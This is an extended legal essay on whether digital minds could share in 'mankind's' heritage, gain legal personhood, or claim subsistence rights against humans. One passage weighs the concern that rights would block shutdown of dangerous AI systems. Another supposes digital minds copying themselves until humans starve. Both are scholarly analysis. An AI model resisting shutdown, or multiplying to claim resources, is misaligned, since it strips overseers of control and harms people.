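The ordinary meaning of "mankind" is the human species. The Law of the Sea Convention is equally authentic in six languages, and the French and Spanish texts use *humanité* and *humanidad*, which also refer to humans. The climate treaties protect "present and future generations of humankind". In 1996, the International Court of Justice explained the value of the environment by referring to "human beings, including generations unborn".

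The best argument for reading "mankind" to include all digital minds is that the word's meaning could develop, as that of "comercio" did in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*. But there the Court only extended a word that already meant trade from goods to services. Extending "mankind" to all digital minds would replace the class of beneficiaries with a much larger one, and the parties would probably have to agree to that, at least through consistent practice.

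Some texts on future generations exclude digital minds less clearly than the word "humankind" does. The 2024 Declaration describes future generations as "all those people who do not yet exist and who will inherit this planet". A country that recognised digital minds as persons could argue that they are among these people. But the drafters almost certainly had humans in mind, and the Declaration begins from human rights and human needs.

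Digital descendants of humans have a better case. Suppose a laboratory scans a dying woman's brain and runs a detailed copy that remembers her childhood and recognises her children. It would be strange if mankind's heritage belonged to her grandchildren but not to the copy. But the copy does not fit easily into a "future generation", because it continues someone who has already lived. Minds that the copy later designed would be a new generation, but might have nothing human except their ancestry. If ancestry were enough, almost any AI system could qualify, since humans build them all and train many on human writing. A court that wanted to include only some digital minds would therefore have to decide how much human memory or character is enough, and none of these texts provides a test.

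Digital minds could also benefit without counting as part of mankind, because the Authority would pay states rather than individuals. A state could spend its share on digital minds, subject to its duties to its residents. The formulas that the Authority's finance committee has studied take account of each state's population, so a state could also gain by having digital minds counted as residents. If the Authority shared its income strictly by population, a country of 10 million people would receive about 0.12%. If that country ran 8.2 billion digital minds and persuaded the Authority to count them as residents, it would receive about 50%. Other members would have a strong reason to refuse, so the question of whether digital minds count might first arise as a dispute over money.

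### The transfer of unowned resources

Suppose a company mines nodules under a contract with the Authority and uses the metal to build computers for digital minds. The benefit requirement in Article 140 applies to "activities in the Area", which the Seabed Disputes Chamber interpreted in 2011 as covering extraction but not the later processing of metals on land. A contractor owns the minerals once it has lawfully recovered them. If it recovers ore worth $1 billion and the final rules set a royalty of 5%, it must pay the Authority $50 million and can devote the remaining $950 million to digital minds. Whether digital minds count as part of mankind affects only who may share in the $50 million.

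The company would violate the Convention's rules if it refused to pay on the ground that all the material was for digital minds. It would have no defence if "mankind" means only humans. If "mankind" includes digital minds, the company could claim that it was already benefiting part of mankind, but Article 140 requires a benefit to mankind "as a whole", and the company cannot choose the beneficiaries in place of the Authority.

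| Source of the resources | If only humans count | If digital minds count too |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed, with the Authority's contract | Lawful if the company pays and follows the rules | Same, but digital minds may claim part of the payments |
| Seabed, with an American licence only | Disputed | Disputed, for the same reasons |
| Moon or asteroids, under the Outer Space Treaty | Probably lawful without a claim to territory | Easier to defend |
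| Moon or asteroids, for a party to the Moon Agreement | Unsettled until the parties create a mining regime | Same, with digital minds among those who may share |

A critic could use the human-only reading to argue that a space mine serving only digital minds does not benefit "all countries". The argument would probably fail against a single mine, since states have not required satellite companies to benefit everyone. It would be stronger if a few companies took so much of the Moon's scarce ice, or so many of the asteroids within reach, that other countries could no longer use space. Those countries would then have little left of the freedom to explore and use space that Article I gives all states.

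The claims of future humans add little to these results. The trustees described by the Court must pass on dignified living conditions, and people could have those on Earth even if every asteroid were turned into computers. Closing off so many options would go against Brown Weiss's principles, but these concern Earth and do not bind states.

If digital minds belong to future generations, a company could present the transfer as a gift to posterity, but it would still have to leave something for later minds. The first digital minds to reach the asteroids would themselves be a present generation, and Brown Weiss's principles would bar them, like humans, from using up everything within reach.

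## How existing law gives rights to corporations, rivers, ecosystems and animals

Even if digital minds are not part of "mankind", a legal system could give them rights, as many already do for other non-humans. Companies have owned property and gone to court for centuries. Since 2008, lawmakers and judges in several countries have also given rights to rivers, forests and animals, some of which need the same land and water as people.

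Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties. Companies, cities and, in India, Hindu deities have it, so a legal person does not need a mind. Particular laws determine which rights a legal person has. For example, a statute may let a company own land but not vote, and a constitution may give a forest a right to exist but no right to own property. Rights under a human rights treaty differ because the state owes them under international law, and their holder may be able to complain to an international court or committee if national courts refuse to help.

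### Companies

Governments give companies legal personality by registering them, and directors act for the companies. In Europe, companies also have some human rights. The property article of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles "every natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. The European Court of Human Rights has also heard companies' claims about free expression, fair trials and privacy.

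The European Court of Human Rights' best-known corporate case concerned Yukos, a Russian oil company that the authorities pursued for taxes from 2004 until its liquidation in 2007. UK Human Rights Blog's *Strasbourg’s €1.8bn award against Russia* (2014) explains that the Court found in 2011 that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare its case and had violated the company's property rights in the way it imposed and calculated penalties. In July 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay the shareholders €1,866,104,634, according to the American Society of International Law. Monckton Chambers' *ECtHR’s Largest Ever Award of Compensation* (2014), published by the chambers of the company's barrister, calls this by far the Court's largest award for financial loss. Yukos had claimed about €38 billion.

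The company no longer existed, so the money was to go to its shareholders. The company's right therefore ultimately served human interests, but they were the interests of investors, and the award equalled about €13 for every resident of Russia. In 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country could refuse to pay, partly because the money would come from a budget that had already lost the company's unpaid taxes, which the state needed to meet its obligations to citizens.

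A state cannot lawfully use its own constitution to avoid a treaty judgment, but under the property article it may already collect taxes, control the use of property in the general interest, and take property in the public interest. A European government can therefore tax companies to feed its residents, if the tax is lawful and proportionate.

Most other human rights bodies do not let companies claim rights of their own. In 1989, the Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint from a newspaper publisher in Trinidad and Tobago because only individuals can complain under the ICCPR. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about the American Convention on Human Rights in *Advisory Opinion OC-22/16* (2016). The Convention defines "person" as "every human being", and the court found that this excludes companies whether the words are read literally or in light of the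 treaty's purpose. The decision was unanimous (Mejía-Lemos 2018, *Advisory Opinion OC-22/16*).

The judges also found no wider trend towards giving legal entities human rights. Among the systems they compared, only the European one and the UN committee on racial discrimination clearly accepted such entities as victims. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made exceptions for indigenous and tribal communities and for trade unions, which are groups of humans. But every country that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction gave companies some fundamental rights under its national law, most often to property, expression, petition and association.

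Corporate property conflicted directly with human subsistence in *Sawhoyamaxa v. Paraguay*. Companies owned the ancestral land of an indigenous community that was living beside a highway. Paraguay argued that an investment treaty with Germany protected the companies' owner. The Inter-American Court replied that the treaty allowed expropriation for a public purpose, and that Paraguay had to apply it consistently with human rights.

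People without a recognised claim to the land have much less protection. In most countries, a company can evict tenants who cannot pay, or fence off a field that neighbours used for grazing, and a court will not normally consider who needs the land more.

### Rivers and ecosystems

A company has directors to look after its interests. When lawmakers or judges give rights to a river, they also have to decide who may act for it:

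| Holder | Source of its rights | Who acts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | An Act of Parliament (2017), which makes it a legal person | Two guardians, one nominated by Māori tribes and one by the government |
| Nature, Ecuador | The constitution (2008) | Any person, community or people |
| Atrato River, Colombia | A Constitutional Court ruling (2016) | Guardians from the government and the river communities |
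| Mar Menor lagoon, Spain | An Act of Parliament (2022), which makes it a legal person | Committees of officials, residents and scientists, though anyone may sue |

The Whanganui Act settled a dispute between Māori tribes and the Crown that had lasted more than a century. It transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river itself, and it describes the river as a source of "spiritual and physical sustenance" for the communities living along it. But Parliament left existing private property rights and water rights unchanged. A hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters under permits that predate the Act.

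Ecuador's constitution gives nature the right to exist, to maintain its life cycles and to be restored after damage. It also gives people a right to benefit from natural wealth in order to live well. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court applied these provisions to Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest reserve. A state mining company held concessions over about two-thirds of it. The Court banned mining there because it might drive rare species to extinction, even though scientists could not be certain that it would.

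*Nature as a Rights-Holder* (Moreira Mendonça and Martin, 2026) accurately describes the ruling as putting biodiversity ahead of extractive interests, but the ruling did not put it ahead of people's basic needs. The local government had brought the case, and the Court also found violations of the rights to water and to environmental consultation. The state lost possible revenue and jobs because of the ban, but the ban protected the rivers that nearby communities used.

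Illegal gold miners had polluted Colombia's Atrato River with mercury, and indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities could no longer rely on it for water and fish. Colombia's Constitutional Court found violations of their rights to life, health, water and food security, and recognised the river as a subject of rights. It ordered the government to stop the illegal mining, clean up the river and restore the communities' traditional means of feeding themselves. The river's rights therefore reinforced the people's claim to subsistence, at least in the ruling. Iglesias Vázquez (2026), in *La naturaleza como sujeto de derechos en la Opinión Consultiva OC-32/25*, notes that Colombia's rulings on ecosystems have been difficult to implement and that compliance has sometimes worsened.

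In Spain, more than 600,000 people signed a petition for the law that gave rights to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon where fertiliser from intensive farming had contributed to mass deaths of fish. The law requires the authorities to restrict activities that harm the lagoon. Those restrictions mainly threaten the profits of commercial farms rather than anyone's food supply. The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, but Spain's Constitutional Court upheld it by a majority in November 2024. The Court found that the law did not diminish human dignity, because people can live with dignity only in a suitable natural environment.

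An Indian case shows why a legislature may want to settle details such as liability before a river becomes a legal person. In March 2017 a court in the state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons, with duties and liabilities as well as rights. The state government asked who would pay compensation if a river flooded and drowned someone, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

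### The Inter-American Court's 2025 opinion

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an opinion on climate change. In the resulting *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), also known as OC-32/25, the court called the recognition of nature as a subject of rights a legal development that strengthens the long-term protection of ecosystems. It also held that states must protect and restore ecosystems. The judges approved the passage on nature's rights by four votes to three, according to Earth Law Center's *In Landmark Opinion, Inter-American Court of Human Rights Recognizes Rights of Nature*.

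Commentators disagree about whether the Court gave nature rights. Moreira Mendonça and Martin think it recognised nature as a rights-holder for the first time. Iglesias Vázquez thinks it endorsed a trend in national law towards recognising nature's rights, without creating a new right under the American Convention. Her reading fits the text better, because the Court did not change the Convention's definition of "person" or let nature bring a case.

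The Court justified the rights of nature largely by their benefits to humans, writing that these rights help keep essential resources available for present and future generations, and that a healthy environment is indispensable for human rights. Judges Mudrovitsch, Ferrer Mac-Gregor and Pérez Manrique argued in a separate opinion that ecosystems have value whether or not they are useful to people, and that anyone should be able to sue on nature's behalf without having suffered harm. But they defined nature to include present and future humans, so even on their account its rights are not simply opposed to human interests.

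Two of the three dissenting judges published their reasons:

- Nancy Hernández López, the Court's president, considered the rights of nature desirable but said that only states could add them to the Convention. In her view, judges may expand what an existing right covers, but they may not create a new kind of holder. She relied on the 2016 opinion about companies, and pointed out that the Convention's rules on complaints and compensation assume a human victim.
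- Patricia Pérez Goldberg objected that Chile and Colombia had not asked about the subject. She found "nature" too vague, and asked what would happen if a farmer had to control pests to save a crop. Since nature cannot choose a representative, she also warned that people could use its rights to advance their own agendas.

The third dissenter was Humberto Sierra Porto. The Court told Iglesias Vázquez that it would not publish his opinion.

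Hernández's argument is hard to answer under treaty law, and it would apply to any other non-human holder of rights. The majority could reply that human rights treaties must develop with the times, but that does not explain how judges can replace an express definition that the states agreed on.

Iglesias Vázquez tests what the opinion would mean for subsistence with an example. A state bans felling and restricts grazing so that a forest with its own rights can recover, but indigenous communities live off the timber and pasture. The Court told states to seek indigenous peoples' consent and not to take climate measures that damage their cultural and natural heritage. If the communities refuse, the state must stop or change the measure, so the human claim prevails over the forest's. The Court also wanted the transition to a low-carbon economy to protect poor people's livelihoods and subsistence.

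It is also unclear who could bring a case on behalf of nature. The opinion does not name a representative or settle whether the 2016 rule limiting victims to humans still applies. Moreira Mendonça and Martin suggest, as a temporary solution, that human victims bring the case and the Court order the state to restore the ecosystem as part of the remedy. Under that arrangement, the Court still could not hear a case about damage to an ecosystem unless people had also been harmed.

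### Animals

Most countries protect animals by imposing duties on people, such as a ban on cruelty, without giving the animals rights. Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further in January 2022 in a case about Estrellita, a woolly monkey. A librarian had kept her at home for 18 years, until the authorities seized her and sent her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. Before learning of the death, the librarian had filed for habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention, to get the monkey back.

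The Constitutional Court held that individual animals have rights because they are part of nature. It found that the authorities had violated Estrellita's rights by moving her without considering her particular needs, and that the librarian had violated them by keeping a wild animal as a pet. The librarian had also brought the case on Estrellita's behalf, which supports Pérez Goldberg's concern about representation.

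The Court accepted that animals matter for their own sake, not just for their usefulness to humans. But it held that rights must reflect how species naturally interact, so a predator does not violate its prey's right to life, and humans, as omnivores, may eat other animals. The Court gave animals rights without putting human subsistence at risk by expressly accepting fishing, hunting and farming as ways of obtaining food.

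American courts have refused to go this far. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, sought habeas corpus for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. New York's highest court ruled against it five to two in June 2022. The majority held that habeas corpus protects human liberty, and linked rights to the capacity to accept legal duties, which elephants lack. It also feared that a ruling for Happy would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and thought the legislature should decide the issue. Judge Wilson argued in dissent that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law then denied most other rights.

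The argument from duties has a weakness, since babies cannot accept duties either. The majority answered that humans as a species can. On that test, digital minds that could keep contracts and obey laws would have a better claim to rights than elephants.

They would have more difficulty under the reasoning of Colorado's Supreme Court, which unanimously rejected a similar case about five elephants in January 2025. The state's habeas corpus statute applies to a "person", and the court held that an elephant is not one, however intelligent or socially sophisticated it may be. Legislatures can also rule out legal personality in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred it for animals, parts of the natural environment and AI systems.

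### Whether the new holders have displaced human subsistence

In all these cases, lawmakers and judges gave rights to new holders without cancelling anyone's right to food or water. The closest thing to an exception is a 2011 case in Ecuador, where the government went to court on behalf of nature to stop illegal gold mining in Esmeraldas province. Soldiers destroyed the miners' excavators, and some people lost their income. But the miners had no permits, and their work was polluting rivers that other residents relied on, so the case gives little support for putting a non-human's welfare ahead of human survival.

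Conflicts have been fairly mild partly because humans and ecosystems often need the same thing. Clean water in the Atrato benefits both the river and the people who fish in it. Digital minds would more often compete with humans for resources, since a data centre that takes a town's water leaves less for residents without improving what remains.

A river's size also limits its claims. It may need more water or less pollution, but it cannot copy itself. None of these laws gives a rights holder a larger share because it would gain more well-being. A company is more like a digital population, because it can acquire property without limit and its owners can register as many subsidiaries as they like. States respond by taxing and regulating companies and by not giving them votes.

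A legislature could give digital minds rights like those of the Mar Menor lagoon, which might protect existing minds from damage or deletion without giving them a claim to anyone's food, although preserving them would still require some electricity. If it instead gave them a company's right to own and acquire property, they could outbid people for land, water and electricity.

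## Whether human rights treaties could cover digital minds

A legislature can give digital minds rights in its own country, but this would not give them rights under the two Covenants. Treaty rights would require courts and committees to interpret the existing text more broadly, or states to amend the Covenants or write a new treaty. Any of these changes would affect human residents, because a government could then cite its treaty duties to digital minds to justify cutting what humans receive.

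### "Everyone" and the "human person"

Most Covenant rights belong to "everyone", a word that neither treaty defines. The ICCPR uses "every human being" in Article 6, on the right to life, but "everyone" in Article 16, on recognition as a person before the law. A lawyer for a digital mind could argue that the drafters chose the wider word deliberately.

The context is against reading the treaties to cover digital minds. For example, their preambles refer to the "human person", and Article 11 of the ICESCR refers to "himself and his family". The Universal Declaration, on which both treaties build, describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". Digital minds might have both, which is a reason to protect them but doesn't show that the treaties already do.

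A more promising argument concerns the term "natural person", which lawyers use for individual humans as opposed to companies. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that "natural" here means the opposite of "conventional", not of "manufactured". A company exists because the law created it, but a human exists whatever the law does, and so would a digital mind. They therefore see no contradiction in calling a digital mind a natural person, just as a state might recognise extraterrestrials who sought refuge on Earth. This argument is persuasive for national laws that leave "person" undefined, but less helpful for the Covenants, because their preambles refer to the "human" person.

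Courts have often let the meaning of rights develop. The European Court of Human Rights called its Convention a "living instrument" in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), when it ruled against the birching of a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man. In 1929 the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that women were "persons" who could sit in the Senate, which few people had expected when the constitution was written in 1867. But neither ruling extended rights beyond humans, since *Tyrer* expanded what existing holders were entitled to and the Canadian case ended an exclusion of women.

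Courts have been more cautious about whether a new kind of being holds rights at all. In *Vo v. France* (2004), a woman lost her pregnancy because of a doctor's mistake. The European Court of Human Rights declined to decide whether "everyone" in the right to life includes an unborn child, because European states disagreed. If judges hesitate over a being that is biologically human, they are unlikely to include software without clear agreement among states. A detailed copy of a human brain would have a better case, since it could claim to be a human person who had survived in another form.

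Yuval Shany, who led the later drafting of General Comment 36, distinguishes recognising new rights-holders from reinterpreting old rights or adding new ones in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* (2023). He considers recognising new rights-holders a departure from the traditional system. The new holders he discusses are online personas with rights separate from those of the people who created them, not conscious machines. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), he warns against relying too heavily on courts and committees to update treaties, and reports that many human rights specialists fear "rights inflation". He was writing about rights for humans affected by AI, but the same concerns apply with more force to digital minds, because states would owe duties to a population they had never agreed to protect.

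### Amendment and new treaties

States could explicitly include digital minds by amending the Covenants. Under Article 29 of the ICESCR, any party may propose an amendment. If at least a third of the parties (58 of 173) want a conference, the UN Secretary-General must convene one, and a majority of the states voting there can adopt the amendment. The General Assembly must then approve it, and two-thirds of the parties (116) must accept it before it comes into force. It would bind only the states that had accepted it. The ICCPR has the same procedure.

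States have never amended either Covenant. Even minor changes to human rights treaties can take decades. In 1995, the parties to the UN convention on discrimination against women agreed to give its committee more time to meet, and thirty years later too few had accepted the change for it to take effect.

A new treaty would be easier to bring into force, because its drafters could require far fewer ratifications. The 2006 convention on the rights of persons with disabilities needed only 20. But a treaty on digital minds would bind only the states that joined, so the same mind could hold rights in one country and be property in another. Companies could then run their digital minds wherever those minds had the fewest rights.

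Current international texts weigh against extending human rights treaties to digital minds. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI that advises governments against giving AI systems legal personality. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI protects human rights against harm from AI, and its explanatory report warns against treating AI systems as human in ways that interfere with human dignity. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed such a law.

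*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that work on institutions for the rights of digital beings should start early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, which would leave little time to deliberate once the question became urgent. The amendment procedure supports their concern, since a digital population could multiply many times while an amendment was still waiting for governments to accept it.

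### What one country can grant or refuse

A state that gave digital minds rights under its own law would still have treaty duties to humans. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. So a state that left its residents without food or water could not defend itself by citing a constitutional right to electricity for digital minds.

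Several American states have moved in the opposite direction:

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's code |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and ten other categories |
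| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" |

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes all four laws as bans and counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. But *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) notes that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed only a general definition. Tennessee's law is also worded as a definition, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Utah's law, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Code, 2024), is the broadest. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and also covers bodies of water, plants and weather.

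Many sponsors of bills against AI personhood want to stop companies from blaming their software. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and gave the example of a company that blames a self-driving car for a crash. Oklahoma's House passed the bill by 94 votes to two. Other sponsors have religious reasons, such as the sponsor of an Ohio bill, who argues that only humans are made in the image of God.

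The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws and bills expires or requires lawmakers to reconsider the science. It proposes a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the evidence has changed. This would keep companies liable today without settling the status of systems not yet built. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. Legislatures can also repeal these laws, which makes them less permanent than a treaty or constitutional ban.

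The laws would do little to prevent the test transfers. A state can spend public money on things that are not legal persons, such as parks and wildlife, so a ban on personhood would not stop Utah from cutting food support to run digital minds. The ban would stop the minds from owning property in their own names, but AI Frontiers notes that these laws do not settle whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is already a legal person. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts and serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

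### Corporate status or legal identity

Governments that wanted to recognise digital minds would have to choose what kind of legal person to treat them as. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional personhood, which companies have, from legal identity, which is a state's recognition that an individual already exists as a person. A state can change a company's rights for policy reasons or dissolve the company, but it cannot lawfully cancel a human's right to life just because that right has become inconvenient.

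Their case for legal identity does not assume that AI systems are conscious. They argue that the law would become incoherent if it treated very humanlike systems as objects while people tried to marry them or leave them money. Fictional personhood, as corporations have, would solve some of these problems, but a corporation ultimately depends on humans to act for it. They tentatively conclude that legal identity may be best for some advanced future systems, but that today's chatbots should remain objects.

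Each status poses a different risk to human subsistence. A digital mind with a company's rights could buy land and electricity, but it would have no claim on the state if it ran out of money, and the state could tax or dissolve it. A mind with legal identity might have a claim to support that the state could not withdraw. Coherence is also a weak reason to create such a claim, since a state could let people leave money in trust for a robot without promising to keep every robot running.

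Some opponents want to reserve rights for humans because they fear losing control of AI. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who worry that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Others, such as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, think that calling robots persons dehumanises people.

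Alexander and Simon reply that switching a digital mind off is different from deleting it. The mind can resume later if the operator saves its state, so they compare the shutdown to quarantine or pre-trial detention rather than execution. American law already permits such restrictions on humans to protect the public if the procedure is fair, and they propose periodic or continual safety reviews for suspended minds. This is a good answer to the objection about dangerous systems, but it does not address the concern about resources, because a safe digital mind could still need the electricity that a hospital uses.

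### Digital minds as a people

Common Article 1 protects peoples, so digital minds might seek protection as a group. In 1989, experts convened by UNESCO listed features that peoples tend to share, including a common history, language, culture, territory and economic life. They added that the group should want to be a people and have institutions to express its identity. A long-established community of digital minds could meet most of these criteria. But the experts were describing groups of "individual human beings", and so was the 1945 memorandum on the UN Charter.

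The will to be a people would also be hard to verify. A company could design a million minds to share a language, a founding story and a strong wish for self-government. If those traits were enough to qualify as a people, anyone with sufficient hardware could create one and control what it wanted. States that worry about secession by human minorities would have even more reason to refuse to recognize a people made by a company.

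If states did recognise a digital people, its means of subsistence would be the computers, power and cooling that kept its members running. A government that cut off all three would deprive that people of its means of subsistence. But Article 1(2) protects a people's "own" means of subsistence, so the article would not entitle digital minds to take the herders' land in the land transfer.

The hardest case would arise if digital minds had depended for years on a power station on the land that the company took. The herders would demand the land back, and the minds would argue that losing the station would deprive them of their subsistence. The "in no case" rule cannot protect both groups if they need the same site. A court could hold that unlawfully taken land never became the minds' own, though the minds might have had no part in taking it. A fairer order would return the land and require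 the company or the state to supply power from elsewhere, because a people's ancestral land, unlike electricity, cannot be replaced.

Digital minds could weaken human claims without forming a separate people. If courts accepted that they belonged to the existing national people, human residents could no longer object merely because some of the country's oil revenue went to digital minds. They would have to show that the government was dividing the revenue unlawfully.

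### When both sides hold a right to subsistence

If states amended the ICESCR so that "everyone" included digital minds, being digital could well count as an "other status" on which Article 2(2) forbids discrimination, alongside grounds such as race, sex and birth. But the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts different treatment if it has a reasonable and objective justification, which includes a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

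Equal rights would not entitle everyone to the same things, because humans need food and digital minds need servers. Bostrom and Shulman hold that beings of equal moral status may deserve unequal treatment when their interests differ, as when doctors give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient will benefit more. In that example the treatment goes to whoever gains more, but the minimum core of a right depends on what each holder needs.

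Imagine a town with 600,000 units of electricity a day. It has 100,000 human residents, who each need five units for clean water, cooking, heating and medical care, and 100,000 digital minds, who each need one unit to run. Suppose also that a digital mind always gains more well-being from an extra unit than a human would. The town could divide the supply in several ways:

| Rule | Each human receives | Each digital mind receives |
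|---|---|---|
| Meet everyone's minimum | 5 units | 1 unit |
| Give everyone the same amount | 3 units | 3 units |
| Produce the most well-being | 0 units | 6 units |

A rule of equal benefit could mean that everyone gains the same amount. If the town counts the gain as a day of continued life, this rule gives the same result as the rule of minimums. In the basic-income example, most of the money goes to whoever gains most per unit, and that reasoning leads to the bottom row instead.

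The top and bottom rows contrast a right to a minimum with a claim to whatever produces the most welfare. Under a right to a minimum, a digital mind that has the unit it needs has no further claim, even if a second unit would make it ecstatic. Efficiency reduces its claim further, so a mind that runs on half a unit can claim only half a unit. Under a welfare-maximising rule, a super-beneficiary can keep claiming resources as long as it gains more from them than others would.

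Including digital minds would still change what a government could do above the minimum. When the Committee assesses cuts, it compares their effects on Covenant rights, and it would now count the effects on digital minds. A city that reduced its residents' water from 150 litres a day to 60 in order to keep existing minds running might have a good defence if no other source was available. A city that shut down its digital minds to light a golf course might violate their rights.

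The budget transfer would remain unlawful, because it would still leave humans without essential food and water. The state could not justify its cuts by the needs of minds it had yet to create, since those minds would not yet hold rights. Article 2(3) might give a developing country more room to favour humans, because it lets such countries decide how far to guarantee economic rights to non-nationals. Digital minds from abroad would probably be non-nationals.

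### Copying and equal minimums

The town's supply is exactly enough for everyone. If each digital mind makes one copy of itself, there will be 200,000 digital minds, and the combined minimum will rise to 700,000 units. An equal percentage cut would leave each human and each mind with about 86% of what it needs. After ten doublings from the original population, there would be 102.4 million minds, and everyone would receive about 0.6% of the minimum. Every human would die, even though the town never gave a digital mind more weight than a human.

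Human populations can also outgrow their resources, but a government normally has decades to build power stations and farms. A company could create the extra minds in an afternoon and put the state in apparent breach of the minimum core before anyone could respond. To use a lack of resources as a defence, the state might have to cut all its other spending to support the copies.

The town could instead make digital minds take turns. If it kept giving each human five units, it would have 100,000 units a day for the minds. After one doubling, each could run every other day. After ten, each could run one day in 1,024, or about once every three years. Alexander and Simon's distinction between suspension and deletion helps to justify this, because a saved mind can resume, unlike a human who has starved. The difference in treatment would therefore have a reasonable and objective basis. But a mind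 that runs so rarely would lose its work and most of its relationships, and an indefinite suspension might be little better than death.

A family of copies could instead share a single entitlement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related AI instances might share some rights, such as ownership of intellectual property. Sharing a subsistence minimum is harder to defend if, as they also think, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. Once two copies have had different experiences, they may be as distinct as human twins, who each have their own entitlement to subsistence.

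A better rule would require whoever makes a copy to pay for its upkeep in advance. This would stop a company from creating minds and leaving the public to support them. But the money would not help if electricity were scarce, so the state would then also need to limit the number of copies. A digital mind might call this limit discrimination, since the ICCPR gives men and women the right to found a family, but the speed of copying reasonably justifies stricter rules for digital minds. The state would have to introduce the limit before the copying began, because each new mind would have the same right to minimum resources as the original.

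## How far subsistence rights have been enforced

A government planning the budget transfer would want to know whether anyone could stop it. For much of the twentieth century, many lawyers thought courts should not enforce economic and social rights, because they did not consider these rights justiciable, meaning suitable for a judge to decide.

One reason was cost, since a judge who orders housing spends public money, whereas a judge who forbids torture mostly tells officials to stop doing something. It is also hard to say what counts as an "adequate" home, and voters choose governments, not judges, to set budgets. In 2004 Stewart and Dennis, then both lawyers at the US State Department, argued in *Justiciability of Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights* against an international complaints procedure for these rights. Two rights can be equally important and still need different institutions,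 so supporters of the procedure were wrong to say that if all human rights are indivisible, all need equivalent enforcement.

But fair trials and elections cost money too, and "fair" is no more precise than "adequate". Courts can also review whether a policy is reasonable without writing the budget, as the judges did in *Mazibuko*. The objection to court enforcement is weakest for deliberate cuts, because a judge can suspend an order that gives data centres priority over households without designing a water system.

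In December 2009, Latvia's Constitutional Court struck down pension cuts that the government had made during the financial crisis. The government had reduced pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who still had jobs, citing the conditions of its international loans. The court ordered the state to repay the money, and the government complied. Courts have found it harder to make governments provide something new.

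### Housing in South Africa

Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people, more than half of them children, who had built shacks on private land near Cape Town. In 1999 the authorities evicted them and destroyed the shacks, and they moved to a sports field, where they had only plastic sheeting for shelter.

In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v. Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court held that the state's housing programme was unreasonable because it did not provide for people in desperate need. The judges declared what the government had to do but did not give the claimants a right to houses or set a deadline. Under a separate agreement, the authorities had promised the claimants basic building materials, water and toilets. Grootboom, one of the claimants, was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

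Other people gained more from the case than she did. In 2004 the government created an emergency housing programme, and courts later relied on the judgment when requiring cities to find temporary accommodation for people facing eviction.

### School meals in India

In 2001 a civil liberties group asked India's Supreme Court to act against hunger in Rajasthan, where people were starving during a drought while government warehouses held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. That November, the Court turned the benefits of several existing food programmes into legal entitlements. It ordered every state to provide a cooked lunch with at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein in government primary schools on at least 200 days a year.

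Many states missed the six-month deadline. The Court kept the case open for years, issued further orders and appointed commissioners to report on whether officials were obeying. The programme eventually reached more than 100 million children. In 2010 the economist Farzana Afridi found that the meals reduced pupils' daily calorie shortfall in Madhya Pradesh by almost 30%. In 2013 India's parliament passed a law entitling about two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain.

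The judges deserve only part of the credit, because Tamil Nadu had served school lunches since the 1980s and a national campaign pressed other states to comply. The case is still encouraging for residents facing the budget transfer, because India, too, had the means to feed people and was not using them for that purpose. But nobody else was eating India's grain, while in the budget transfer digital minds would already be using the power and money that a court wanted to return.

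### Health care in Colombia

Colombians can ask any judge to protect a fundamental right by filing a *tutela*, a petition that requires no lawyer and that the judge must decide within ten days. In 2008 they filed more than 140,000 *tutelas* about health care, many because an insurer had refused a treatment.

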